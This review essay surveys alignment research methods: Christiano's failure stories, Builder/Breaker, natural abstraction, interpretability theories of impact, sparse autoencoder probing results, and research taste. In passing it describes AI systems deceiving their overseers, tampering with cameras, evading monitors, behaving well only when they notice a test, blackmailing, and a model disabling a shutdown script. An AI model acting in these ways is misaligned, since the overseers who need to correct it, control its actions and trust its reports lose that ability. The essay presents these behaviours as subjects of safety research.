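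The receiver also repeats the idea in different words, draws diagrams for the transmitter to correct, and tries to write the claims in formal logic. While an idea is still vague, the receiver assumes there is something interesting in it and helps to find it. Once there is a firm proposal, the receiver criticizes it as hard as possible. Anybody else in the room says less than about 10% of the words and watches for moments when the two think they agree but have understood different things.

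Delaying criticism makes sense because people stop offering half-formed ideas if others attack them at once. But the method depends on the listener noticing what is missing, and two people with the same background will often miss the same things. MIRI's advice not to admit anyone who doesn't seem to match the group's "vibe" makes this more likely. A group can protect itself by bringing in an outsider when it is ready to criticize a proposal.

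Researchers who work alone can get some of the same help by writing. Wentworth tells them to publish the intuitions behind their strategy as well as the strategy itself, and to put concrete examples before the general explanation. He advises theorists to sketch possible experiments and experimenters to sketch the theory behind their work. He adds that experienced researchers ignore most posts they don't find promising. A beginner whose post gets no response can't tell whether the idea is wrong or nobody read it. Wentworth says beginners are much more likely to get feedback if they message experienced researchers and ask for it.

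### Looking for a story in which the method fails

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's alignment team, looks for a training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story about how it would produce an egregiously misaligned AI. He calls an AI egregiously misaligned if it strategically deceives people and resists their attempts to correct it. The method also has to be competitive, meaning that developers who use it don't fall far behind those who use an unsafe one.

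Whether most alignment techniques work depends on what neural networks happen to learn as they get larger. Christiano wants a method that works whatever they learn. That is a harder goal, but he thinks it makes the research quicker. One person can often think of a way a method could fail in much less time than it would take to measure how the method behaves in practice. Christiano can also use simple, extreme cases, because the method is supposed to work in those too.

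His first example starts with an ordinary way to train a useful AI:

1. The AI sees the world through cameras and controls some machinery. Developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions.
2. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and the developers train a second model to predict these ratings.
3. When the AI has a task, it searches for the plan whose predicted video would get the best rating.

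Christiano then tells a story in which this goes wrong. The predictive model comes to represent the world better than the people who rate the videos understand it. Some plans gain influence over the world in ways that the model predicts but people can't see. With enough influence, the AI can tamper with the cameras, and faked footage can look better than any real outcome. So the search finds a plan that quietly gathers resources and uses them to fake the footage.

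Christiano then adds detail to see whether the story still makes sense. Perhaps the AI's task was to design a computing cluster. It changes some configuration files in a way that leaves a security hole nobody understands, and sends an innocent-looking email that brings in an outside attacker. The attacker corrupts the tests that measure the cluster's performance. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, though it could take a long time. He only needs it to be possible to reject the training method and look for a better one.

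One commenter made the story easier to picture by imagining dim goblins who have a human-level AI. The goblins want it to assemble furniture, and they forget about anything that goes behind a screen. The AI can block their view, fetch finished furniture from the office next door, and get the credit for making it.

In the next method, AI assistants help the people who rate the plans by pointing out consequences they have missed. Christiano's failure story involves things that happen off screen, such as the code running on somebody's computer. The main AI's model can predict these things, but the search that produced it was too large to divide into pieces that an assistant could check. People would have to trust a model they can't question or give up its predictions, and giving them up would make the method uncompetitive.

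His third method, imitative generalization, tries to avoid this by searching only for models of the world that a person could understand with help. This time he imagined an AI that models the world atom by atom and reads its training data off the simulated computer. Such a model would predict the data perfectly without including anything about people or cameras. But no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that includes that computer, so the story was inconsistent. Christiano was briefly reassured, then found that the story still worked if the AI's concepts were alien or only somewhat simpler than people's. He went back to improving the method.

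When he can't think of a failure story, he describes the method more precisely, which usually makes one easier to find. He drops any story that contradicts something he knows about the world, and may write down that fact as an assumption.

The loop can succeed in two ways. It can produce a precise method for which nobody can tell a failure story, an outcome Christiano gave a 25–50% chance. Researchers should then build and test that method. It can also produce a general account of why the methods keep failing, which would show where the difficulty lies.

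### Objections to failure stories

Critics say that these stories involve unrealistic networks, since nobody expects a real one to simulate atoms. Christiano replies that a method that fails when an AI thinks in a simple way is unlikely to work when it thinks in a complicated one, because he has seen no method that relies on the complexity. This is a good reason to take simple cases seriously, but it doesn't show that a method with a failure story will fail in practice. If large networks turn out to be honest for reasons nobody can yet explain, Christiano will have rejected methods that work. He accepts that risk because he can't be sure the networks will be honest.

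Others think Christiano has set himself an impossible task, because any method will fail under some conditions. He replies partly from intuition, comparing an AI that turns on its developers to a malicious file that, once unzipped, starts recording everything typed on the computer. He thinks careless programmers might allow that, but good ones should be able to rule it out. A critic replied that nobody can yet sketch the code that would rule it out for AI. Christiano also argues that in theoretical computer science and mathematics, people surprisingly often either solve a problem or learn why they can't. This argument is more persuasive, although problems in those fields usually have exact definitions and he admits that his is incredibly imprecise. He lists feasibility among his biggest concerns. But he also counts explaining why he can't solve the problem as a success, and if his failures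 do add up to such an explanation, the gamble is reasonable even at much lower odds than he gives.

The third objection is that working on paper isn't enough, and he mostly agrees. He expects experimental work to eventually take orders of magnitude more effort than theory. Only experiments can show, for instance, whether a safe method costs 1.01 or 101 times as much as an unsafe one. He thinks there is about a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming, and he wants theory and experiments to proceed at the same time.

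Even if the research succeeded, some doubt would remain, because Christiano doesn't expect a proof of safety. At best, researchers would have convincing arguments and several years of failing to find a failure story, which is only as reassuring as the search was thorough. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked about this in the comments. Around 2016, people had objected that AI assistants of the kind in the second method couldn't help someone check a translation if the people involved knew only one of the languages. Shah thought the story about off-screen events was mostly a clearer version of that objection. Christiano answered that he treats any story as plausible until somebody shows otherwise. But he took years to act fully on this one. He said that he had thought until mid-2017 that such a method might work without too many big changes, that too many parts might have been broken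 for him to give each the attention it deserved, and that he had left theory for a while to do applied work.

Christiano points to cryptographers, who began by telling stories about how somebody might learn a secret and gradually replaced those stories with exact definitions. Wei Dai, another commenter, said that cryptography had made him a lot more pessimistic about alignment, since security proofs can rest on wrong assumptions. Christiano thinks theorists can usually describe the attacks that a proof leaves open, and that practical systems break mainly because people don't care enough about security. He said that concrete cases of subtle, surprising errors might change his mind. Cryptographers also have real attackers, who expose attacks they missed, and this is a stronger test than having a handful of researchers look for failures in a method they would like to work.

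A later reviewer of the essay considers *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* the next round of the loop. This longer document is about getting an AI to report what its model of the world contains, including what the cameras don't show. Christiano then turned to what he called heuristic arguments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* describes this work as an attempt to solve alignment with "galaxy-brained math proofs", and expresses doubt about it because nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments and crude tricks. Christiano had already given that possibility even odds. His change of tools suggests that the original loop had reached neither kind of success by then.

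### Breaking many proposals

Readers can practise Christiano's alternation without expecting to finish it. tsvibt recommends the game Builder/Breaker, in which one side proposes a safe AI and the other works out why it would fail, and advises researchers to play it five or ten times as much as they otherwise would. For example, they might break five proposals, do something else for a while, come up with one or two proposals of their own, and then break those along with some published ones.

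Beginners should mostly work on complete proposals. Otherwise they may not notice a shell game, in which the hard part always seems to be in some other component. Suppose one researcher designs an AI that obeys a monitor and assumes the monitor recognises harmful plans. A colleague designs a monitor that recognises harmful plans, as long as the AI describes its plans honestly. Each design looks fine alone, but together they need an honest AI, which nobody has designed.

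After each failure, tsvibt wants the researcher to generalise boldly, for instance by claiming that no proposal can work unless it does X, and then to look for counterexamples. Steinhardt also wants researchers to rule out whole approaches, but only when they have an argument that the approach can't work. tsvibt accepts that most of these broad claims will be wrong but thinks they are better than having no hypothesis. That is fine as long as the researcher keeps looking for counterexamples, but one who stops may abandon a good direction because of one bad proposal.

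### Checking mathematics against ordinary things

Researchers can try to replace an experiment with a proof, but a proof shows only that a conclusion follows from some definitions. In *Principles for Alignment/Agency Projects* (2022), Wentworth therefore advises researchers to spend most of a project finding the right definitions. He suggests starting with an intuitive story and several examples, then looking for a definition that fits all the examples and makes the story provable.

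Wentworth illustrates the first step with a story about modules, the semi-separate parts of a network. If a module passes only a little information to the rest, there should be many ways to change its insides without changing what the network does. So modular networks should keep performing well when their weights change slightly. Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, replied that the same argument could apply to a network that is all one module. Another commenter added that a network with two modules might have less freedom, because it has to behave in a particular way in two places. Wentworth had said that such a story is useful even if it turns out to be wrong, and readers could find the gap in this one without running an experiment.

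Wentworth researches natural abstraction, the idea that the world favours certain ways of summarising it, so that very different minds would end up with many of the same concepts. In *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), he says that he gets feedback by checking his mathematics against ordinary physical systems. His standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision between molecules multiplies any error in an observer's knowledge of their motion. If each collision made the error ten times larger, an error of one part in a thousand trillion would become as large as the motion itself after only 15 collisions. After a short time, the only useful facts left to any observer are the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box.

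He and his collaborators argue from cases like this that information that travels far through a system must also be recoverable from many separate parts of it. For example, a thermometer gives about the same reading in any corner of a settled gas. If they found an everyday system where far-reaching information had no such copies, that would count against their theory.

This feedback is real but selective. Wentworth asks why nearly every technical diagram consists of boxes and lines, and wonders whether that format is natural for any high-level description. A commenter offered the simpler explanation that people draw only the diagrams they can follow. A diagram of why methanol freezes at −98°C and not −96°C would have far too many arrows, so nobody draws one. If researchers choose examples from things people already understand, they will keep finding that the world can be summarized neatly.

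Another commenter accused Wentworth of jumping from a few examples to a general theory, and doubted that an AI would naturally share human concepts such as love or humour, which may depend on how human minds work. These concepts matter more for alignment than the temperature of a gas, and no number of successful checks on gases would show whether an AI shares them. Shimi also warned in 2022 that researchers can become so attached to a neat definition that they stop seeing what it leaves out. Wentworth replied that when no definition is right, the concept was usually confused to begin with. That may often be true, but a researcher who believes it has less reason to look for what their definition misses.

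In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth says he works on problems that would block many plans, which partly protects him if any one plan fails. His forecasts are harder to defend. In the original *The Plan*, he gave himself better than even odds of succeeding in time, but by the end of 2025 he called his main result a major foothold and said he didn't yet know what the next one would look like.

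### Finding out whether one is any good at it

Researchers who get little feedback on their ideas also get little feedback on their ability. Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018 and received his first grant for alignment research about a year later. In 2021 he guessed that someone with his background who knew what they wanted could get a grant in a few months. A grant shows that a funder found a plan credible, but the plan may still be wrong.

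In the comments on tsvibt's guide, one reader pointed out that many people believe they are good at big-picture thinking, but most of them are less useful than they think. The few who could contribute have no quick way to show it, perhaps even to themselves. tsvibt thinks the obvious test is to pay newcomers to think from scratch for one to four years, which is expensive for everyone. A cheaper test is for newcomers to keep another job, spend five hours a week on the problem, write about it, and do more only if they make progress. tsvibt has suggested this to about ten people and doesn't know whether it worked for any of them, though a few researchers at MIRI, including tsvibt, may have started roughly that way.

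## How do the guides say to choose a project, and does reasoning from impact help?

A researcher can run careful experiments for years without making any AI system safer. Hamming told scientists to work on important problems. Many alignment guides ask more specifically for a theory of impact (also called a theory of change), an explicit account of how a piece of research would lead to safer AI. Interpretability is a good field for examining this practice because its researchers have listed their theories of impact, criticized them publicly, and tested part of one quantitatively.

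### One project, link by link

Suppose a researcher wants to train a linear probe to detect when a current language model is lying. Later, AI companies might run similar probes on every new model before release, and a probe might show that a model is deceiving its testers. The company could then fix the model or hold it back. Several things have to go right for this to happen, and the table lists an invented probability for each.

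| Link that must hold | Chance, if the links above it hold |
|---|---|
| The probe detects lying, and not just talk about lying | 60% |
| It still works on much more capable models | 40% |
| Companies use it | 50% |
| It catches lies that cheaper tests miss | 30% |
| The company acts on the warning, and no competitor releases an equally dangerous model | 50% |

Multiplying these gives a 1.8% chance, about one in 55, that every step works out. A plan like this sounds much more likely when told as a story, because no single step looks hopeless.

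That number alone isn't a reason to drop the project, since other projects may do worse. The table is more useful for deciding what to work on next. The link about simpler tests is the weakest, and the researcher can check it this week by asking the model whether it lied or by reading its written reasoning. If that catches the same lies as the probe, the probe adds nothing. If it misses most of them, the researcher might raise the estimate for that link to 60%, which would double the total.

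People can abuse this arithmetic to make a plan look worse or better than it is. A critic can split any plan into ten steps, give each a 70% chance, and claim the plan has less than a 3% chance of working, although later steps are often much more likely once the earlier ones have succeeded. A supporter can add more routes to the same goal. For example, the probe might also help a company train a model not to lie, or give regulators evidence. Three equally good routes would raise the total to about 5%, but adding routes could never raise it above 24%, because they all need a probe that works and keeps working on more capable models.

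### Nanda's list and Segerie's attack on it

In *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (2022), Nanda collected 19 arguments he had heard for how interpretability would reduce the risk of catastrophe. Some are technical, such as checking a trained model for misalignment before release. Others depend on how people respond to the findings. For example, evidence of a deceptive model might persuade companies to slow down. One is only the general claim that it is hard to imagine a world where understanding these systems wouldn't help.

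Nanda suggested that readers rate each argument out of 10, and did this with a small discussion group. The group put speeding up other alignment research first, detecting deception second and auditing a trained model third. He warned that the ratings were off the cuff, but the exercise revealed a disagreement about using interpretability tools in training. Nanda favoured audits. He doubted that the tools would keep working if they were used in training, because training would push the model to evade them. He thought a model that had never had feedback on its internal workings wouldn't know how to hide them. Others thought that using a tool in training could steer the model away from deception early, before it became good enough to fool the tool.

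Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who later co-founded the French Center for AI Safety, replied with *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He mainly claimed that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. If Google DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, he thought it would far more likely have found it by prompting the model than through interpretability. This is an objection to the link about cheaper tests.

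He also attacked the idea of listing every feature in a model and looking for the dangerous ones. A feature that responds to guns may only mean that the model can recognise a gun, and a model needs some representation of lies to understand a novel. As for predicting what future systems will do, he pointed out that researchers had mostly used interpretability to explain behaviour that ordinary tests had already found.

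Richard Ngo strongly disagreed, and thought this was the wrong way to reason about new science. He argued that nobody could have described the uses of electricity before knowing what it was, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He agreed, though, that too many junior researchers were probably working on interpretability. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds that a critic of the whole field has to show that interpretability wouldn't noticeably help in the vast majority of plausible futures, so a defender only has to describe some where it would.

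Ngo's examples are a good reason to have some people study how networks work. Survivorship bias makes them less helpful to someone choosing between two projects, since Galileo is remembered because he was right.

Nanda has said he largely agrees with the replies by Ngo and Rohin Shah. He goes back and forth on whether researchers should think about theories of impact day to day or just do good science. Either way, he would rather have several theories in mind than reason back carefully from one "specific and fragile theory of change".

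### What happened with sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders, one of the techniques Nanda has beginners learn, rebuild a model's activations from a small number of features chosen from a dictionary of many thousands. For some time, researchers judged autoencoders mainly by how accurately they rebuilt the activations with a given number of features. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind worked on this for much of 2024. They later said they had learned little in the first six months about whether autoencoders would make models understandable, because they couldn't tell how much it helped to reduce the error without eliminating it.

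So Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues picked a task that people outside interpretability would also care about. In a post from March 2025, they tested whether autoencoders help to detect users who are asking for something harmful. They expected autoencoders to have an advantage on unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activations, so it can fit accidental patterns in its training data. A probe that uses only a few readable features should be more likely to rely on the ones that matter.

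They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts to a version of Gemma 2, an open model from Google, and tested them on 3,850 others. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, and some harmless prompts asked for something harmless to be done with harmful text, such as counting its words. The test prompts used different jailbreaks and different harmless requests from the training prompts.

The ordinary probe scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the familiar prompts but did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. When the team trained an ordinary probe on the rebuilt activations, its score fell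 by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones, so the autoencoder was discarding information that the probe used.

Autoencoders did help the team find a fault in the data. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two groups. The team fixed this before the main comparison, which made the comparison slightly unfair to autoencoders, since the ordinary probe would otherwise have learned the same accidental pattern.

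In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) got similar results. They tested autoencoders in conditions that should have suited them, such as scarce data and wrong labels, and found no consistent gain over simple methods. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results kept disappearing once they tried hard to find a strong baseline, although they had wanted autoencoders to do better.

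The DeepMind result is harder to interpret. The team came to doubt that even a perfect autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, and if it shouldn't, the task was a poor test of the method. They gave more weight to how few tasks anyone had found where autoencoders clearly won, and they cut back their work on autoencoders but kept them as a tool for exploring. Their doubts about the old score look justified. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used artificial data in which the true features were known. Three of four leading types of autoencoder captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

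### The pragmatic method

In December 2025, Nanda, Josh Engels and other members of the team published *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which explains how they now choose and judge projects. Their main example is about models that behave well because they notice they are being tested.

1. **Start with a theory of change.** People need to be able to check how well aligned future models are.
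2. **Choose a "North Star".** This is a stepping stone towards the theory's goal. Here, it is to stop models from behaving differently during tests.
3. **Find a proxy task.** This is a measurable task that researchers can study today and that stands in for a later goal they can't test yet. Here, they take a current model that behaves differently when it notices a test, and try to suppress that.
4. **Try the simplest methods first.** These include changing the prompt, reading the model's reasoning and training a probe. Researchers develop new methods only when these have failed.
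5. **Keep checking the proxy.** If it stops tracking the North Star, they change it.

Anthropic had a case like this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. Its rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic found a direction in the activations that corresponded to this awareness, and when they subtracted it while the model worked, the rate rose to about 8%. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and autoencoders did no better. The direction might also have contained something that causes bad behaviour, in which case the 8% would be misleading. The DeepMind team doesn't think this happened, but considers it important to check.

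For a proposed proxy task, the team asks whether success would convince them that they were closer to the North Star. They also warn about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it. For example, a lie detector could do very well on a benchmark by spotting models that write "I should lie now", but miss any model that lies without announcing it. The researcher with the probe faces the same problem in the first link of the table.

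Starting with simple methods can also save a lot of work. The team wanted to know why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was about to shut it down partway through a set of maths problems. They read its reasoning and saw that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. When they made clear in the prompt that the shutdown came first, it always complied, so they didn't go on to look inside the model. Another group later found that some of OpenAI's coding models still occasionally resisted shutdown, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

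Researchers can still follow their curiosity under this method, but the team aims to limit this to two weeks. After that, the researcher looks for an objective test of what they have found, such as a prediction about how the model's behaviour will change. If they can't find one, they should normally move on, though they can extend the time once. The team often advises less experienced researchers to pick a provisional proxy task, work on it for a few days, and then decide whether to change it.

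They also recommend settings that resemble future systems, such as real cases of deception or models that reason at length. They say work on toy models, tiny language models and models trained to misbehave needs more justification, because the findings may not carry over.

In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues propose judging academic work by a similar standard, whether its findings lead to concrete decisions outside interpretability research. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 people work full-time on pragmatic interpretability. It summarizes their theory of change as lightweight tools having an immediate, measurable effect on real safety problems. This summary doesn't address whether the tools will work on later models, one of the weaker links in the table.

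### The case for ambitious interpretability

Four days later, Leo Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI, defended the older goal of fully understanding networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He compares pragmatic methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each value tells the programmer a little, and together they can mislead. With a proper debugger, the programmer can look at everything and may notice several mistaken assumptions at once. He thinks full understanding would help most when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour, such as when a model may be secretly plotting against its developers.

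Gao also expects future models to look very different from current ones, and argues that researchers who don't know why a safety method works can't tell when it will stop working. He admits that full understanding may be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the attempt.

He also says that ambitious work has good feedback. In 2022, researchers worked out how GPT-2, a small language model, chooses between two names when it completes a sentence. Their explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between words. Each head has 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Gao's group can now explain behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. To check an explanation, they replace the activity of everything else in the model with average values and see whether the behaviour remains. But these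 results come from new models that the group trained to be easy to understand, and Gao is only guessing that the approach will extend to existing ones.

The autoencoder results are a reason for caution about this kind of feedback, because scores for rebuilding activations also improved steadily but turned out to be a poor measure of usefulness. Gao's tests are stricter, and he says the strictest give every existing method a score of exactly zero, so nobody can mistake current results for success. A high score would still not show whether the explanation helps anyone make a model safer.

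One commenter thought the goal itself was unattainable because AI systems absorb more of the world's detail than any person can hold in mind. Even answering a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that might change the answer. If Gao would accept answers that are only fairly reliable, the commenter didn't see how his goal differed from the pragmatic one. The commenter still liked most of the research and wanted it to continue.

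Another commenter pointed out that pragmatic methods may have a limit, because developers who use a signal inside a model to correct it also reward the model for hiding that signal. Someone who understands the model fully could fix the cause, and might be harder to fool. The commenter called research toward that understanding promising because it could produce results with ten years of effort and perhaps a lot of work by AI systems. The DeepMind team wants its research to be useful within about ten years and especially values work that is useful within two to five, so the two sides disagree partly about how much time is left.

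*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that a project has to choose between understanding a model and improving a metric. Looking inside a model takes extra effort, and if researchers compare the result with easier methods that never look inside, they will keep only the projects that beat those methods, whether or not the projects explained anything. This is a real danger for projects that mainly aim to explain. The DeepMind team partly avoids it by requiring a new method to beat the alternatives, but an explanation only to predict something that nobody would have expected without it.

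### Working backward and working forward

To build a theory of impact, a researcher works backward from the result they want, asking at each step what would have to happen just before, until they reach something they can do this week. Working forward means starting with a method or a strange finding that already gives clear results and asking what it makes possible. In his reply to Segerie, Ngo wrote that alignment researchers rely too much on working backward, while most machine-learning researchers rely too much on working forward.

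People who work backward can make a mistake early in their reasoning and spend years on work that depends on it. Those who work forward get results sooner, but may study whatever is easiest to get results on. The pragmatic method is meant to combine the two. The researcher picks a direction by working backward, then uses experiments on current models to correct it.

Ngo objected in a comment on the DeepMind post. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them, and considering only plans that would work within ten years. He thinks this way of reasoning steers people away from important discoveries. Shah replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements, so people who think such improvements can make AI safer should generally prefer them. Another commenter asked whether open-ended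 curiosity hadn't driven much of the AI progress that created the danger.

The DeepMind team accepts that the most important insights may come from undirected research. Its members disagree about how much of it the field should do, but they think there is already too much because many researchers prefer it. They also argue that it is much harder to know which ideas are great than to persevere with one.

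Their own post contains a counterexample to the two-week limit. One of Lindsey's trainee projects began with a vague question about what the "Assistant" character in a chat model is. The trainees tried things for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent the character. They thought of concrete tests only after that, such as whether strengthening the direction could make a model harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team says the project might have gone nowhere if it had started from proxy tasks. It also thinks Lindsey's group can explore for longer because it has unusually good taste and is among the first to study each new Anthropic model. Most readers have neither advantage, so the limit is probably still sensible for them.

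### Can researchers tell in advance what will matter?

Most of the evidence comes from researchers' accounts of their own predictions. The DeepMind team, who were experienced and knew autoencoders very well, expected probes built on autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but the probes didn't. The team also says it would certainly have predicted in 2024 that autoencoders would make it easier to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, which also turned out to be wrong.

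Segerie later graded his own essay claim by claim and marked himself as basically wrong only about the dangers of publishing interpretability research. He was now unsure whether people do better without interpretability, but still couldn't name a technique from the field that beat ordinary methods at a realistic task with an outside goal. He had become more optimistic about the field overall, mainly because of progress with autoencoders. Autoencoders soon produced the disappointing results above, so his original pessimism about them has held up better than his revision. His grades may also be generous, since he was marking his own work and gave good marks to nearly all the alternatives he had recommended.

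The off-the-cuff ranking from 2022 did rather well. Nanda's group put audits of trained models near the top, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 helped with that kind of audit. This is only one case, and people remember it because it worked. But it fits the rest of the evidence, which suggests that researchers had a fair idea of what interpretability might be used for and were much worse at predicting which method would serve those uses.

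This suggests that a newcomer should commit more to a goal than to a technique. Nanda's team would let someone spend two weeks on one approach to a hard problem and then try another approach to it, without counting the switch as giving up.

### Guidance or justification?

People often write theories of impact for work they already want to do. Nanda was an interpretability researcher when he collected reasons for doing interpretability. *Impact stories for model internals* describes an exercise at a 2023 workshop where many participants were already excited about this kind of research and the organiser wanted to help them think through what they were aiming for. A commenter who was surprised by how much interest two of the theories received suggested that they might appeal to academics aesthetically.

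Even the main example in the pragmatic post didn't begin with a theory of change. Lindsey's team started by wondering what would happen if they steered Sonnet 4.5 towards thinking it was in real use, and found that it blackmailed people more often. Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. The sequence from theory to North Star to proxy task is a way to explain afterwards why the project was valuable.

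There is also some evidence that theories guide work. When members of the DeepMind team studied records of Gemini 3 Pro's training, they found the work much less productive until they had a North Star, or guiding goal, in mind. Two of their trainees set out to stop a model from learning a misleading pattern present in all of its training data, and they kept that goal throughout the project as they tried several methods that failed and changed datasets.

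A theory written afterwards can still be useful, because it may reveal a link that nobody has checked. But it can help a researcher choose a project only if some result would make them change course. Nanda's team cut back its work on autoencoders after predicting how they would perform on a particular task, testing them against a simple method, and seeing similar failures elsewhere, not because of the 19 arguments on his list. The researcher who wants to detect lies could do the same by writing down, before training anything, that they will drop the probe if simply asking the model catches as many lies.

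## Can research taste be learned from a text?

Nanda's team spent much of 2024 on autoencoders and still misjudged what they would be good for, so experience doesn't guarantee reliable forecasts. But experienced researchers seem to waste less time than beginners, and people in the field usually attribute this to taste. In a May 2025 post, Nanda argues that taste is mostly learned, not mystical or innate, and that people can learn it faster with the right approach, though talent also plays an important role.

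### What taste consists of

Nanda divides taste into four parts. Intuition is the quick feeling that an idea is promising or that a result looks too neat. Conceptual understanding is understanding the subject well enough to explain why an experiment would fail. Strategic judgment is knowing which problems matter, what others have tried and what would count as new. Conviction keeps a researcher going through setbacks.

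Suppose a researcher is studying why a chat model refuses harmless requests, and notices that it refuses twice as often when the request has no full stop at the end. Their intuition is their immediate reaction, perhaps excitement or a suspicion that the result is noise. Their conceptual understanding suggests a possible explanation, that the model may rely heavily on the last few tokens when it decides how to answer. Their strategic judgment helps them see why the result might matter, since developers who test the model on neatly punctuated prompts would underestimate how often it refuses real users.

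The researcher needs taste again at every later stage. They have to decide whether to spend an afternoon on the full stop or go back to the original question. If they pursue it, they need an experiment that isolates its effect, such as sending the same 200 requests with and without the full stop. When they write up the project, they must decide whether this is the main finding or a footnote.

Nanda also describes what such decisions feel like to him. A badly designed experiment makes him uneasy, and he can think of many other explanations for its results, while a good one feels clean. When he cuts a draft, he feels impatient with unnecessary detail until further cuts would lose something important. Beginners can't tell from these descriptions whether their own sense of a clean experiment is any good.

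### How slowly it develops

Nanda compares a beginner's intuition to an untrained neural network. The intuition needs many varied examples, and research provides few. Suppose someone works 230 days a year, gets one experimental result per working day, and finishes a project every four months. In a year they find out how about 230 choices of experiment turned out, but only three choices of project.

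Suppose that 70% of a researcher's choices turn out well, for both experiments and projects, and they want to know whether this is better than tossing a coin. They would need about 37 outcomes to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of mistaking luck for skill. They could get 37 outcomes from experiments in less than two months, but 37 projects would take more than 12 years.

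Nanda recommends learning more from each example and finding examples outside one's own projects. Before asking a mentor which of two experiments to run, the researcher predicts the mentor's answer and reasoning. If the mentor disagrees, the researcher finds out which fact or rule of thumb they were missing. The researcher then repeats the mentor's reasoning in their own words and asks what they left out, which Nanda calls one of his most effective ways of learning from people. Researchers can also read papers this way, predicting the method from the motivation and the results from the method.

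The predictions are most useful when the researcher writes them down with a probability. Someone who makes 20 predictions at 80% confidence and gets only 12 right has good evidence of overconfidence, because a well-calibrated person would get 12 or fewer right only about 3% of the time. A researcher who runs one experiment each working day can make 20 predictions in a month.

### What researchers told an interviewer

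In *A model of research skill* (2024), L Rudolf L tries to find out which mistakes a bright, fast-learning technical person wouldn't notice or couldn't fix quickly. He had a research-oriented master's degree and about six months of full-time research experience. He held structured interviews with Nanda, with Lauro Langosco, who had worked on how AI systems learn the wrong goals, and with one person he doesn't name. He also talked less formally with several others, including Owain Evans, who later supervised him at MATS.

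He concluded that the hard parts are taste, paranoia about one's own results, and communication, and that taste takes longest to develop. Several people told him that junior researchers read too much into their evidence. He asked whether juniors could avoid this just by brainstorming ways the evidence might mislead them. The average answer was that they could, and that many people learn the habit after one round of peer review or have it from the start, so he almost dropped paranoia from his list. Nanda later told people to be more sceptical, with less encouraging results.

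The interviewees' disagreements are harder to identify, because L Rudolf L combined their answers into his own model and rarely says who told him what. He warned that they wouldn't necessarily endorse the model. Nanda's 2025 post agrees with it on most points, but he was one of the three main interviewees, so the two texts are not independent evidence.

The most useful part is an argument that small differences in taste matter a lot. Someone who picks the right move 80% of the time at each step would complete a four-step proof in 41% of attempts, while someone who picks it 60% of the time would succeed in 13%. L Rudolf L had seen something like this during his master's thesis. When he was stuck on mathematics, an hour with a PhD student got him further than several hours alone, and a professor found something that worked in fifteen minutes.

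He suspects that much of a mentor's value comes from speed. A large machine-learning experiment might take a month, while a mentor can comment on ten ideas in an hour, which he calls a speed-up of about 7,000 times. That figure counts every hour of the month, and counting only the 170 or so working hours brings it down to about 1,700. But he also says that a mentor's opinion is a worse signal than a real result.

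### Olah's five exercises

Chris Olah, a pioneer of mechanistic interpretability, starts from the same problem. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses "taste" more narrowly, for the ability to choose good problems, and estimates that a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback on it each year. His exercises replace the real outcome with something quicker and less reliable:

1. Write down a list of research ideas and ask a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, then discuss the ratings that still seem wrong after some thought. The mentor's opinion stands in for months of work.
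2. Notice when other people try an idea one has already had, and compare their results with what one expected. The result is real, although somebody else did the work.
3. Interview researchers about how they pick problems and what their big picture is. This provides their reasons, but doesn't show whether the reasons are good.
4. Read the history of science and ask why some people worked on important directions that their contemporaries ignored. The outcomes are known, often decades later.
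5. Ask how one's own taste and that of one's community have been wrong in the last few years, and state the strongest version of a neighbouring group's view. The signal is other people's disagreement, along with any mistakes that have already come to light.

Olah calls the article a rough note and says he is hardly an expert. He thinks exercises like these helped him and the occasional person he mentored.

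The second exercise comes closest to real feedback, but selective publication distorts it. Suppose other people try 20 of a researcher's ideas, and 8 of them work. If the 8 successes and 2 of the 12 failures are published, the researcher sees an 80% success rate when the true rate is 40%. The researcher can partly correct for this by asking colleagues which ideas they tried and dropped. The fourth exercise suffers from survivorship bias, since books mostly leave out people who pursued neglected directions that led nowhere.

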